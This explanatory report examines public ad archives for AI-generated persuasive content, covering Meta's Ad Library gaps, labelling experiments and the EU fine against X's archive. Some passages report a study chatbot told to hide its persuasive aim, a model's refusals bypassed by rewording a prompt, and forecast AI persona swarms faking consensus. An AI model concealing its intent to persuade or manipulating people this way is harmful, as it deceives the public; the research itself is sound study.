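# Public archives of AI-generated persuasive content as a governance tool

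## What a public archive of persuasive content is, and what AI changes

An ad archive, also called an ad library or ad repository, is a public, searchable record of advertisements that ran on an online service. Facebook, Google and Twitter opened the first large ones in 2018, after reports that Russian organisations had bought ads to influence the 2016 US election. Article 39 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) later made archives compulsory for the largest platforms and search engines.

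Leerssen, Ausloos and colleagues (2019), in *Platform ad archives*, trace the need for such records to personalisation, because only the people an online ad targets see it, whereas anyone can watch a television spot. AI is quickly adding to the material a record would have to hold. US political campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made ads by October 2026, up from almost nothing in the previous election cycle, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

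### One entry, field by field

In April and May 2025, an advertiser named Relief Eligibility Center ran a video on Facebook and Instagram in which President Trump appeared to promise "$5,000 per American". The pictures matched a speech about tariffs in the White House Rose Garden, but the words did not match what was said there. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found the ad in Meta's Ad Library and described its entry in *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*.

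The entry first shows the content, which includes the video, its text and a link to a site offering the cheque. Because the library keeps the video, the investigators could compare it with a transcript of the speech. The entry then names the payer. Meta's *Archived Ad*, a technical list of what each entry holds, notes that the purchaser supplies this name, so the field records a claim about who paid. The entry also gives the campaign's dates and a spending range, here $2,500 to $3,000.

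Impressions, the number of times an ad appeared on a screen, also come in ranges, from under 1,000 to over 1 million. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) estimated from Ad Library data that AI-made ads about one Texas Senate candidate had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. Impressions are easy to confuse with estimated audience size, a separate field that Meta defines as the number of accounts that fit the advertiser's choices. The Tech Transparency Project writes that the Trump video "reached an estimated audience of over 1 million users". If the figure comes from that field, a million people could have seen the video, but the number who did is unknown.

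Those choices are the targeting criteria, the characteristics an advertiser selects to include or exclude audiences. This advertiser chose men and women over 65 in more than 20 states. A notice states that Meta removed the ad for breaking its policy on unacceptable business practices. The notice is undated, so an outsider cannot tell whether Meta removed the ad early or after the advertiser had spent its budget.

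From one entry, an outsider can learn that a campaign made a false promise, cost little and had an elderly audience. Comparing many entries also reveals patterns across advertisers. The investigators ranked advertisers by spending and found that Relief Eligibility Center had spent $141,368 in 90 days, more than Uber. They also noticed that about two dozen advertisers named the same payer, "American Relief Programs". Without any help from Meta beyond the archive, they identified 63 scam advertisers with more than 150,000 ads and $49 million in lifetime spending.

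They could not tell from the entry that AI had made the video. Meta requires advertisers to declare when a political ad shows a real person saying something they never said, but the Tech Transparency Project found no such declaration. Meta's list also contains no field for AI that software can filter and count, so someone who wants to find every AI-made ad in the library has to look at the ads themselves.

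### How an archive differs from labels, totals and private logs

A label informs a person when they receive a message, but it leaves no record for others to search later. A transparency report gives periodic totals, such as removals, government requests or spending. A total could show how many scam ads a platform took down in a quarter, but nobody could use it to find the Trump video or notice the shared payer.

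Regulators can sometimes get more detailed information than either provides. *DSA Recital 96* explains that they may demand data on the accuracy and testing of the systems that moderate content, recommend posts and place ads. This data can include personal information and business secrets that no company could publish, so the general public cannot see it. The DSA also gives access to non-public data to independent auditors and to researchers vetted by a national authority, but a reporter or a rival advertiser has no such right. When a platform removes or restricts an item, the DSA obliges it to send the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement explains a single decision to that user, whereas an archive lets people who were not involved compare thousands.

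### What an archive is for

The most immediate purpose is to let outsiders find abuses. Leerssen and colleagues stress how varied those outsiders are: journalists, academics, activists, authorities and rival advertisers, each with their own reason to look. The European Commission takes a similar view. In a passage that Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, quotes, it lists scams, fake advertisements and "coordinated information operations" among the things archives help to detect. (An influence operation, the more common term, is a coordinated campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it.)

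An archive should also deter advertisers. One who expects a reporter or regulator to read an ad may decide not to run it, even if nobody ever reads it. Leerssen and colleagues propose this as a theoretical effect, and it seems to depend on the advertiser having something to lose. The scam network is a discouraging case. The Tech Transparency Project published the telltale patterns in the network's disclaimers in October 2024, but ads with the same patterns were running in 2025.

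The remaining purpose is evidence for policy. The DSA's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 95* reproduces, justifies archives as a way to support "supervision and research into emerging risks". This use depends most on completeness, the share of items belonging in an archive that a user can find there. Someone looking for scams can use an archive that misses half the ads, because the gaps don't invalidate the scams they find, but a legislator can't use it to learn what proportion of political ads used AI, because the missing half may be quite different from the rest. Deterrence fails in a different way, because the advertisers with the most to hide will leave a box unticked if that keeps their ads out of the archive.

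### Why labels do not settle the matter

The obvious alternative to an archive is an AI label, a notice shown to the audience with an item that AI made or altered it. Several jurisdictions now require these labels for some content. If labels made AI-generated content much less persuasive, the case for building archives would be weaker.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this at Stanford on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read one message supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or social media platforms' liability. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers edited them only to correct factual errors, according to their 2025 preprint. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that an expert AI model had written the text,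 that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author.

On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so few had missed it. The label was also new information for many of them, since only 31% of the unlabelled group thought that AI had written the message.

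The null result has limits. The label described an "expert" model, which may have added credibility even as it disclosed the use of AI. The researchers chose subjects on which few people hold firm views, and they planned the sample to detect differences of about 3 points, so they could have missed a smaller effect.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, studied the question in conversations rather than written messages and added a second kind of disclosure. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and was instructed to persuade through facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third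 group saw the same card with three additions: the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions word for word, and the fact that it had been told to conceal its aim.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label had no measurable effect. The test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction, a margin the researchers had set in advance. Adding the aim and instructions cut the shift by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). It also led people to judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and to favour stronger penalties for it.

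The label more likely made no difference because knowing who wrote an argument gives people little reason to reject it, whereas knowing that someone built the speaker to change their mind does. Participants' prior knowledge can't fully explain the result. Between 98% and 99% of them in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, but in the Stanford experiment the label was news to many readers and still changed nothing.

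Labels seem to have a different effect on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-made images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense, since a photograph is evidence that something happened and the label undermines that evidence. Findings on text also differ. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a controlled experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI than when they were labeled as written by a human.

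So labels can help when they are present, particularly with fabricated images, but Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos in the 2026 US races carried no disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the fuller disclosure that halved the chatbot's effect depends on what the campaign chooses to report. They want such statements to be binding and open to audit. Someone would then have to compare the disclosure card with the instructions actually in use, which requires a record outside the conversation. Half of the persuasive effect also remained in their experiment, even though participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, and few real users would look at it for that long.

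### What AI changes for record-keeping

Ad archives developed to record fixed messages that somebody paid a platform to show to many people. AI makes a persuasive message less likely to be fixed, to run as a paid placement on a platform, or to be shown to many people.

With AI, a message no longer needs fixed wording. Senior Health Daily USA, another advertiser in the Tech Transparency Project's investigation, ran 59 identical copies of one ad, which are easy to match. A language model could instead have produced 59 variants, which are versions generated from one brief, template or prompt but worded differently. A keyword search would find only the variants containing words the searcher guessed. Meta's format can hold several texts within a single ad, but it has no field to connect separate ads that came from the same prompt.

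A message may also have an audience of one. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Standard for Universal Digital Ad Transparency* notes that platforms serve digital ads to one user at a time, which already defeats the methods researchers use to monitor broadcasts. But the same ad still goes to thousands of users, so one copy can represent them all. A chatbot writes each reply for one user, in response to what that user has just typed. Large experiments have found such conversations persuasive. In the UK study, every participant may have read different sentences, though the chatbot's instructions, a few paragraphs long, were common to their conversations. Storing every transcript would fill an archive with users' private remarks, while storing only the instructions would show what the campaign was trying to do but not what the chatbot told people.

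When advertisers do not declare AI use and viewers cannot recognise it, the remaining clue to a media file's origin is provenance metadata, data embedded in the file that records how and with what tool someone made it. Related techniques hide a watermark in the image or sound. *In Transparency We Trust?* (Molavi Vasse'i and Udoh, 2024) rated invisible marks of this kind above visible labels, but only as "fair", because they are of little use without reliable detectors. Detection sometimes works. Tuquero reports that after the governor of Texas posted an altered picture of the Senate candidate James Talarico in June 2026, Google's Gemini identified most or all of it as made with Google's own AI. A picture from another company's generator might have carried no mark that Gemini could detect.

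AI also adds a new stage at which persuasive content can be rejected. Rejected content used to be mainly ads that a platform blocked before publication or removed later. Now a model can refuse to write the message, or a campaign can generate a hundred versions and discard all but one. While Rauchfleisch and Jungherr were preparing their experiment, GPT-5.6-terra declined in five of ten trials to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". After they softened the clause to say that some such people "may pay more tax", the model complied in all ten trials. No ad archive would record the refusals or the small change in wording that got round them.

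The hardest gap to close is persuasion that nobody pays a platform to carry. The AI-made videos about Talarico appeared in Meta's archive because a group had bought Facebook ads. The group also shared most of them as ordinary posts on its X profile, where a record of paid ads would not pick them up. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of a larger threat from crowds of AI-run personas that infiltrate online groups, coordinate and adjust in real time. According to *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a summary from the University of British Columbia, the researchers fear "synthetic consensus", a false impression that everyone agrees. That is a forecast about a coming generation of systems, but the gap already existed for fake grassroots accounts, which used to take a large staff to run. Leerssen and colleagues pointed out in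 2019 that such accounts escape ad archives altogether, and that the archives might even encourage them by making paid advertising the more exposed route.

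## Meta's Ad Library: which political ads it caught and which it missed

Paid political ads should be the easiest kind of persuasion to record, because the platform handles both the message and the money. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, opened its archive of these ads on 24 May 2018, ahead of that year's US midterm elections. Leathern (2018) set out the rules in *Shining a Light on Ads With Political Content*. Every ad about an election or a political issue in the United States had to carry a "Paid for by" line that linked to the archive, which anyone in the world could search. In October the company added a report on total ads and spending, which Kulkarni (2018), in *Introducing the Ad Archive Report*, presented as a quicker way to find those figures. The UK got its own version in December.

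### How an ad enters the library

An advertiser first has to prove its identity and location. Edelson, Dey and colleagues (2019) went through this procedure in *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency*. They uploaded a US identity card, received approval about five minutes later and could start posting ads at once. They had 30 days to answer a postcard that Facebook sent to check the address. Facebook did not vet the "Paid for by" text, so a Vice News reporter was able to place ads that appeared to come from US senators.

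For each ad, the advertiser then decides whether it is political and, if so, selects a category and attaches the disclaimer. The archive relies mainly on these declarations. Facebook adds declared ads to the archive and does not appear to check afterwards whether they belong there, according to *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022). Facebook also reviews undeclared ads, mostly with software and sometimes with human reviewers. Whether the public can later find an undeclared political ad depends on whether and when this review detects it.

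| What happens to a political ad | Does it run? | What the public can find afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser declares it | Yes | The ad, the declared payer, and ranges for spending and impressions, for seven years |
| Review catches it before it runs | No | Nothing |
| Software or a user's report catches it later | Yes, until Facebook stops it or the campaign ends | The ad and a notice that it ran without a disclaimer, for seven years, but no payer |
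| Nobody catches it | Yes | Nothing once it stops running, outside the EU and UK |

An advertiser who is caught running an undeclared political ad therefore reveals less than one who declares it. NetLab UFRJ's *Threads*, a chapter of a 2026 index of platform transparency, reports that library entries for these undeclared ads still didn't name the payer when researchers in Rio de Janeiro and Cambridge assessed Meta's library for the index.

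### What counts as political, and where

What the library keeps depends on two definitions. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* treats an ad as political if it is by or about a candidate, party or political figure, is about an election, referendum or social issue, or is regulated by law as political advertising. Any ad from a candidate or party counts, even one for campaign T-shirts. For other advertisers, someone has to judge the content, which is hard with social issues. Facebook's guidance covered "sensitive topics that are heavily debated", with a different list for each country, and required disclosure only if the ad sought to influence public opinion. When three of the researchers behind the 2022 audit applied Facebook's wording to 300 ads that Facebook had flagged, they could not agree on 69. One difficult type was property listings with a candidate's yard sign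 visible in the photograph.

Facebook's rules on which ads had to be declared also varied by country. In early 2021, it required advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics and social issues in around 60 countries and territories. In about 60 more, advertisers had to declare only ads about elections and politics, and everywhere else declaration was voluntary.

How long ads that nobody has marked as political stay visible also depends on where they run. In most of the world, they are visible only while they run. According to Meta's *Ad Library Tools*, the library keeps every ad shown in the EU for a year after its last impression, and NetLab UFRJ found the same coverage in the UK. An undeclared ad for a Brazilian candidate therefore disappears from public view when the campaign stops running it, a year sooner than one for a British candidate would.

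### Three archives in 2018

Edelson and colleagues compared the new archives of Facebook, Google and Twitter in the months before the 2018 midterms. They collected 1.3 million ads up to 21 October, including everything in Google's and Twitter's archives but only about 75% of Facebook's. Facebook had blocked their first collection tool in July, and the official tool it offered from September returned at most 8,000 results per search.

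| | Facebook | Google | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads collected | 1.26 million | 41,000 | 1,808 |
| Scope | Candidates, elections and national issues | Ads featuring federal candidates or officeholders | Federal candidates at first, then other elections and national issues |
| Payer | Unchecked text | Text and a vetted tax or election number | Text and, where available, billing details |
| Spending per ad | Range | Range | Exact |
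| Targeting criteria | None | Age, gender, location, some keywords | Age, gender, location |

Facebook's archive listed 30 times as many political ads as Google's, but much of that gap came from the inclusion rules. Among ads bought by federal candidates, which all three archives covered, Facebook had about 11 times as many as Google. Those candidates may have spent the same amount on each platform, since the estimates are $12 million to $60 million for Facebook and $13.5 million for Google. Facebook's estimate is so wide because its archive reported spending in ranges. Google published ranges too, but it also published exact weekly totals for each advertiser, which made it possible to check how inaccurate an estimate based on ranges could be. Adding up the lowest possible figure for every Google ad gave $11 million, when advertisers had spent $45 million.

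Researchers found 96,106 ads in Facebook's archive that had run without a disclaimer before Facebook caught them. Advertisers had spent at least $42.8 million on these ads. Google and Twitter seemed to have no way of adding ads late, so similar ads on their services would not appear in their archives, and the count doesn't show that Facebook did worse. Twitter had also left out four federal candidates' accounts. After the researchers reported this, Twitter began archiving the accounts' new ads but did not add the old ones, and 11 more accounts were still missing when the researchers wrote their paper. Facebook kept the content of ads it had removed, behind a warning, whereas Google and Twitter replaced it with a notice about a policy violation.

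Users could not always retrieve the ads that the library held. Shortly before the European Parliament election of May 2019, the browser maker Mozilla found that it could no longer download the full list of Facebook's political ads. Mozilla's *Ad Transparency Report* (2019) warns that Facebook had declined to fix the fault.

### What volunteers saw in Brazil

The 2019 comparison could not count ads that Facebook had missed, because its main source was the archive itself. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) collected ads independently of the archive during Brazil's 2018 elections. More than 2,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that copied each ad marked "Sponsored" in their Facebook feeds, and 715 used it actively. Between March and October, the extension collected 239,000 ads from 40,000 advertisers. It did not pick up official campaign ads, which carried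 an additional "Electoral Propaganda" tag, so any political ad in the collection was one that its advertiser had not declared.

The team trained a neural network on 20,000 ads, about half of them from Facebook's archive, to recognise ads that resembled declared political ones. The network classified 835 of 38,110 Portuguese-language ads from the official campaign period as political. In testing, it had wrongly flagged 1% of non-political ads, a rate that could have produced nearly 400 mistakes here, so the researchers read 300 of the 835 themselves. They found that 279 were political, 19 were not, and two were unclear. Only 34 of the 835 had the same text as an ad in Facebook's library.

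Advertisers seem to have had different reasons for not declaring their ads. Ninety of the ads included a phrase such as "Propaganda Eleitoral" and the advertiser's tax number, as Brazilian law required, so these advertisers were open with viewers even though they had not declared the ads to Facebook. Others had a reason not to declare their ads, because the law let only parties and politicians pay for electoral ads. Of the 232 advertisers behind the political ads in the hand-checked sample, 28 were not politicians, parties or news organisations.

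Roughly 2% of the apparently ordinary ads were therefore political. Calculating the share of political ads that Facebook missed would require dividing the undeclared political ads by all the political ads the volunteers saw, including the declared ones. Le Pochat and colleagues nevertheless compare the 2% figure with their own miss rates. The volunteers were also self-selected, and the extension could not record what they viewed on their phones.

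### The 2022 audit

To calculate a miss rate, Le Pochat and colleagues used the library's website, which lists every ad while it is running. Between July 2020 and February 2021, their software visited the site about once a day and copied all running ads from every page (the Facebook account an advertiser uses) that had appeared in Facebook's recent reports on political advertisers. Fourteen days after first seeing an ad, they checked whether Facebook had marked it as political. They gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages. Advertisers had declared 4.1 million of these as political, and Facebook had caught another 72,678.

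To find the missed ads without relying on their own definition of a political ad, the researchers used Facebook's rule that political actors must declare every ad they run. They compiled lists of candidates, parties and committees from election authorities, campaign-finance databases and the categories pages had chosen for themselves. Then they counted the ads from those pages that nobody had marked as political.

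| Ads from clearly political pages | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared ads | 11,356 | 122,973 |
| Caught by Facebook within 14 days | 416 (3.7%) | 6,010 (4.9%) |
| Missed | 10,940 | 116,963 |
| Missed, as a share of all their ads | 0.96% | 4.5% |

The US archive was almost complete for these advertisers because American campaigns declared nearly everything. Facebook caught an even smaller share of undeclared ads in the United States than it did worldwide. The archive had large gaps in countries where campaigns declared less. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings*, from the New York University group that took part in the audit, puts the share of missed ads at 45% in Malaysia, 37% in North Macedonia and 34% in Argentina. One cause may be that Facebook's software handles some languages poorly, though the researchers could not separate this from other differences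 between countries.

To measure how often Facebook wrongly flagged ads as political, three of the researchers examined 300 randomly chosen US ads that it had flagged. They judged 166 of them, or 55%, not to be political, and 73 of those just advertised a product or service. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one from a Las Vegas Ford dealer that read "Shopping for a new car?" Public health messages about COVID-19 were also common among the misclassified ads. These mistakes harm advertisers too, since Facebook stops an ad when it flags it.

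Facebook caught half of the ads it detected within two days. But at least 55,148 ads had been running for over a week, or had already finished, by the time it acted. Catching an ad late still adds it to the archive, but doesn't help the people who have already seen it.

The weakness of self-declaration was plainest after the November 2020 election, when Facebook suspended political ads in the United States and declared ads could no longer run. In the following months, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones. Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, told NPR (2021) that many advertisers "kept running ads and just stopped declaring them as political".

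All these miss rates are probably too low. The audit followed only pages that had declared a political ad or had one caught, so it left out advertisers who never declared their political ads and were never caught. It also counted misses only among obvious political actors, whose ads should be the easiest to recognise. The false-alarm rate is less certain outside the United States, because the researchers checked only American ads by hand.

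### What the errors do to a count of spending

During the audit's seven months, advertisers spent between $12.2 million and $20.7 million on ads that the library marks as having run without a disclaimer. That total includes some car ads and health notices, and it leaves out some undeclared political ads. The audit's figures can be used to roughly correct for both errors and estimate how much advertisers spent on undeclared political ads.

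| Spending on undeclared political ads | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in the library | $12.2m | $20.7m |
| Minus wrongly flagged ads (55%) | −$6.7m | −$11.4m |
| Plus missed ads | +$4.6m | +$9.2m |
| Corrected total | $10.1m | $18.5m |

The correction assumes that wrongly flagged ads cost as much as the others on average and that the US error rate applies everywhere. Facebook publishes no spending for ads it considers non-political, so the researchers estimated spending on missed ads by giving each one the average cost of the same page's political ads.

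The corrected total is only 11% to 17% below the library's because the two errors partly cancel out. The reporter would still be badly wrong about who spent the money, since more than half of the sum in the library came from advertisers with no political purpose, and nearly half of the undeclared political spending is missing from it.

These errors hardly matter for all political advertising in the dataset, which cost between $944 million and $1.43 billion. The spending ranges introduce far more uncertainty. But the errors could matter a great deal in a country like Malaysia. If the missed 45% of ads cost as much on average as the rest, the library would show $55 of every $100 that these political pages spent on ads.

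### Meta's answer and the library today

Meta told NPR that advertisers had properly disclosed the "vast majority" of the political ads in the audit, and that the findings suggested potential problems with "less than 5 percent of all political ads". That is consistent with the audit's figure of 4.5%. The researchers' headline finding was that Facebook had made the wrong decision on 83% of the undeclared ads that either it or they considered political. Meta's percentage also counts millions of declared ads, which required no decision from Facebook. It is the better guide for a historian adding up what the main US campaigns spent, but the 83% is more useful to anyone looking for advertisers who don't declare their political ads.

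The same gap was visible two years later. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) could give views and spending for only 300 of the ads it had found, the ones Meta had flagged as political. One ad had circulated for 37 days. Meta replied that it has "several layers of analysis and detection", before and after an ad goes live.

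The researchers had recommended that Facebook archive all ads, which would let people find a political ad even if nobody had labelled it. The library now comes closest to this in the EU, where, according to NetLab UFRJ, it names the payer and beneficiary of every ad but lacks detailed spending data. In the UK, it keeps all ads for a year but names the payer only for declared political ones. AI Forensics' *No Embargo in Sight*, which relied on the EU archive, credits Meta with a higher standard of transparency than X, Snapchat or Bing. In Brazil, the public can still see ordinary ads only while they run.

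The system still relies on advertisers to declare their own ads as political, and Meta has since given them new reasons not to. On 6 October 2025 it stopped accepting political ads in the EU, a decision that Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) attributes to "unworkable requirements" in the new EU regulation. Apart from voting information placed by election authorities, a political ad can now run there only if Meta fails to recognise it. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported in September that Irish politicians' ads were still appearing and that Meta rejected those it became aware of. *Meta Is Freezing Political Ads Before Election Day. Here's What to Know* (Greenwood, 2026) explained that Meta was again blocking new political ads in the United States for the last week before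 the November 2026 midterms.

Meta has likewise relied on advertisers to declare their use of AI. They must declare only realistic images, video or sound made with other companies' AI tools. Since 1 June 2026 Meta has also run automated detection, which adds an "AI Info" label to a menu on the ad, but the library's data still has no field for this label. The policy gives no error rates for this detection, and Facebook's record of detecting political ads is a good reason to ask for them.

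The library's oldest entries are disappearing. The first US ads reached the seven-year limit on 24 May 2025. In *The disappearing ad library*, Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, expected deletions to reach the UK that November and the EU in April 2026. Ads from the 2018 midterms should be gone by now, so nobody can repeat the 2019 comparison from the library itself. Edelson and colleagues published the Facebook ads they had collected before the company blocked their tool in July 2018, but the agreement they signed to use Facebook's official tool barred them from releasing the rest.

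## X's ad archive and the European Union's legal duty to keep one

Meta's library shows every ad in the EU, political or not, because Article 39 of the DSA requires it. X, formerly Twitter, has had the same duty since 28 August 2023. It published an archive, but on 5 December 2025 the European Commission ruled that the archive broke the law and fined the company. The decision documents in unusual detail why the archive was of little use.

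### What Article 39 requires

Article 39 applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X reported 109 million in April 2024. These services must keep each ad in their archives while it runs and for one year after it last appears.

The law lists the minimum that an archive must contain. X's archive had a column or a file for almost all of it.

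| Article 39 requires | X's archive provided |
|---|---|
| The ad's content, including the product or brand and the subject | A link to a post |
| The person or organisation behind the ad, and the payer if different | A funder's name, except where X withheld it |
| The period when the ad ran | Start and end dates |
| The main targeting criteria, including exclusions | Segments targeted and excluded |
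| Posts that users have declared to be commercial | A separate file, outside the search tool |
| The number of people reached, by country for targeted groups | Impressions and reach, one country at a time |

Platforms must give the public access to the archive through "a searchable and reliable tool that allows multicriteria queries", so that someone could look for, say, ads for one product aimed at women in Spain. They must also provide access through an application programming interface (API), a channel for automated requests from software. They must leave out personal data about the people who saw an ad and make "reasonable efforts" to keep the information accurate and complete. The article exempts some information about ads that a platform removed as illegal or against its rules. It does not require spending figures or any sign that AI made an ad, though a platform could add both.

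### What happened when someone searched

X's archive required users to select an advertiser from a list, one EU country and a period. A company could use it to see a known rival's ads, but someone looking for deepfakes of a politician, or for every ad about a vaccine, would first have had to know which advertisers ran them. CheckFirst, a research company that the Commission consulted, gave the example of AI Forensics' study of pro-Russian ads on Meta. The same study on X would have required a search that could find campaigns nobody had yet noticed.

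Each search produced a CSV file, a table that opens in a spreadsheet program, and always took at least three minutes and 20 seconds. An empty report took as long as one listing hundreds of ads. The Commission's technical staff found that the user's browser checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and that the system released it only after exactly 100 checks. When the staff made their browser send the checks faster, they got the same reports in about 15 seconds, with no errors.

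X denied having slowed the tool on purpose and blamed its technical architecture. But it had told the Commission that each report "should take 3.334 minutes to process" by design, whatever its size, while telling users in a notice on the site that the wait depended on their search. The 15-second reports make the technical explanation hard to accept. Mozilla's *Full Disclosure* (2024), a test of ad archives done with CheckFirst, recorded waits of five to ten minutes on X. X said it had gradually reduced the response time, which may explain the difference.

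The delay matters most in combination with the compulsory fields. If searches are run one after another, checking one advertiser in all 27 EU countries would take 90 minutes, and checking 165 advertisers in a single country would take more than nine hours.

The file that finally arrived contained links to the ads' posts on X rather than the ads themselves, and advertisers could have edited or deleted those posts since. X's terms of service also forbade users to collect the posts automatically. X argued that storing the ads' content would take a disproportionate amount of computing power, and that it had to respect advertisers' right to delete their posts. The Commission answered that X already stored the content to show the ads, and that the one-year rule exists partly to stop advertisers from escaping scrutiny by deleting their ads.

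X published posts that users had declared to be commercial, such as paid endorsements by influencers, in a separate 13-gigabyte file with at least 161 million entries. Every entry appeared at least 57 times. Without the repeats, the file would have had at most about 2.8 million entries and taken up roughly 230 megabytes. The Commission concluded that X could not have tried opening the file before publishing it.

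The API used the same infrastructure and three search fields as the website, so it would have added little even if it had worked. In repeated trials it returned an error message with a link to X's paid subscriptions, even for an account that paid $100 a month. CheckFirst reported the problem to X in November 2023 and had received no answer by May 2024. X later said it had found a bug and fixed it on 13 July 2024, but the Commission's next trial, on 6 February 2025, also failed.

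The archive did contain some valuable data. X listed targeting criteria in more detail than Meta, and AI Forensics used the archive to investigate ads targeted at people using sensitive personal data. AI Forensics' findings led nine organisations to file a formal complaint in July 2025, described in EDRi's *CSOs file DSA complaint against X over targeted ads using sensitive data* (2025).

Even the targeting data had gaps. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) compared archive entries with the "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices that platforms show to users. Volunteers collected the notices in Germany up to March 2025, using a browser extension. The archives lacked 28.9% of the targeting attributes in the notices on X and 46.5% of those on Google. The paper also found that the archives of X, Google and Meta attributed every criterion to the advertiser, although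 controlled experiments showed that the platforms' own systems had added some of them. As platforms let AI choose more of the audience, it will become harder to tell what the advertiser wanted from a field that records only "targeting".

### How many ads were missing

Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at a complex systems institute in Paris, tested whether X's archive was complete by searching it for ads that people had seen. The ads came from a set of 31,362 shown to 151 X users in France between 1 September 2023 and 18 April 2024. The archive was too slow to look them all up, so Bouchaud searched for a random sample of 250, from 165 advertisers. The archive returned 145 of them (58%). All 250 were less than a year old when Bouchaud reported the results in May 2024, so the archive should have contained them all. Most of the missing ads came from suspended or deleted accounts, whose ads the tool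 could not retrieve.

X objected that the sample was "very limited". The usual formula for the margin of error of a proportion shows how much that matters:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 250) ≈ 0.061

The true share among the 31,362 ads therefore probably lies between about 52% and 64%. The range is wider for all X ads in France because the ads come from only 151 people. Ads shown to the same person tend to resemble each other, so a sample of 250 ads from 151 people carries less information than one from 250 people. In the extreme case, where each user's ads were either all archived or all missing, the sample would amount to 151 independent observations. The range would then be about 50% to 66% if the ads were spread evenly over the users, and wider if they were not. So a third or more of the ads were probably missing, even allowing for X's objection to the sample's size. X's other complaint, that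 the study covered one country in the law's first months, is fairer. The formula also cannot correct for differences between the 151 users and other French users.

Bouchaud also searched the archive for 12,175 ads from 20 of the 200 largest advertisers in France. One advertiser was missing from the archive. Excluding its ads, Bouchaud found 5,768 of the remaining 11,045, or 52.2%. Counting them as missing, which seems the more natural choice, lowers the figure to 47.4%. The smaller random sample gives the better estimate, because with only 20 advertisers the loss of a single account can move the result by several points.

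In its defence, X cited the test by Mozilla and CheckFirst, which it said had confirmed the archive's accuracy. That test looked up ten ads shown to one user, the day after they appeared. Its result and Bouchaud's could both be right if accounts disappear gradually, taking their ads with them, because a check the next day would come before nearly all the losses. Bouchaud's ads were about 135 days old on average at the time of the report, assuming they were spread evenly over the period. A steady loss that leaves 58% after 135 days is about 0.4% a day. At that rate, ten ads checked a day later would all still be there 96% of the time.

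Ten ads are also too few to show that an archive is complete, even on the first day. An archive missing a quarter of its ads would still contain all ten about one time in 18.

The Commission saw entries disappear in its own tests. On 7 May 2024, a report on HeroWarsWeb, a large advertiser in Germany, listed more than 260 ads. On 13 June, a report on the same advertiser and period was empty, although some of the ads were less than a year old. These losses are probably worse for investigators than a random loss of 42% would be, because X suspends some accounts for fraud or manipulation, and those are the accounts whose ads a watchdog would most want to see.

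### X's defence

X's best argument was that the law is vague. Article 39 doesn't define "searchable", "multicriteria" or an acceptable waiting time. It lets the Commission issue guidelines, which the Commission had not done. The Commission replied that guidelines are optional, that the article applies without them, and that waiting for them would have delayed enforcement. It did accept that the law was new as a reason for a lower fine. The vague wording can explain a disagreement over how many search fields are enough, but it can't explain an API that returned errors or a file with 57 copies of each entry.

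X and the Commission disagreed about search fields because they read two paragraphs of the article differently. X said that the first governs how the tool works and the second governs what the archive contains, so a tool with three search criteria of X's choosing was lawful. The Commission read the paragraphs together and reasoned that if the public must have access to the listed information through a searchable tool, users must be able to search by that information. On X's reading, a platform could record the subject and payer of every ad and still prevent anyone from searching by either. The Commission conceded that the search need not cover commercial posts by users.

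X also argued that the phrase "reasonable efforts" required it only to try to build a reliable archive. According to the Commission, the phrase applies only to the accuracy and completeness of the information that platforms collect from advertisers, and the tool itself must be reliable. This could become the most important point for other archives, because if a court sided with X, a platform could defend large gaps by describing the engineering work it had done to avoid them.

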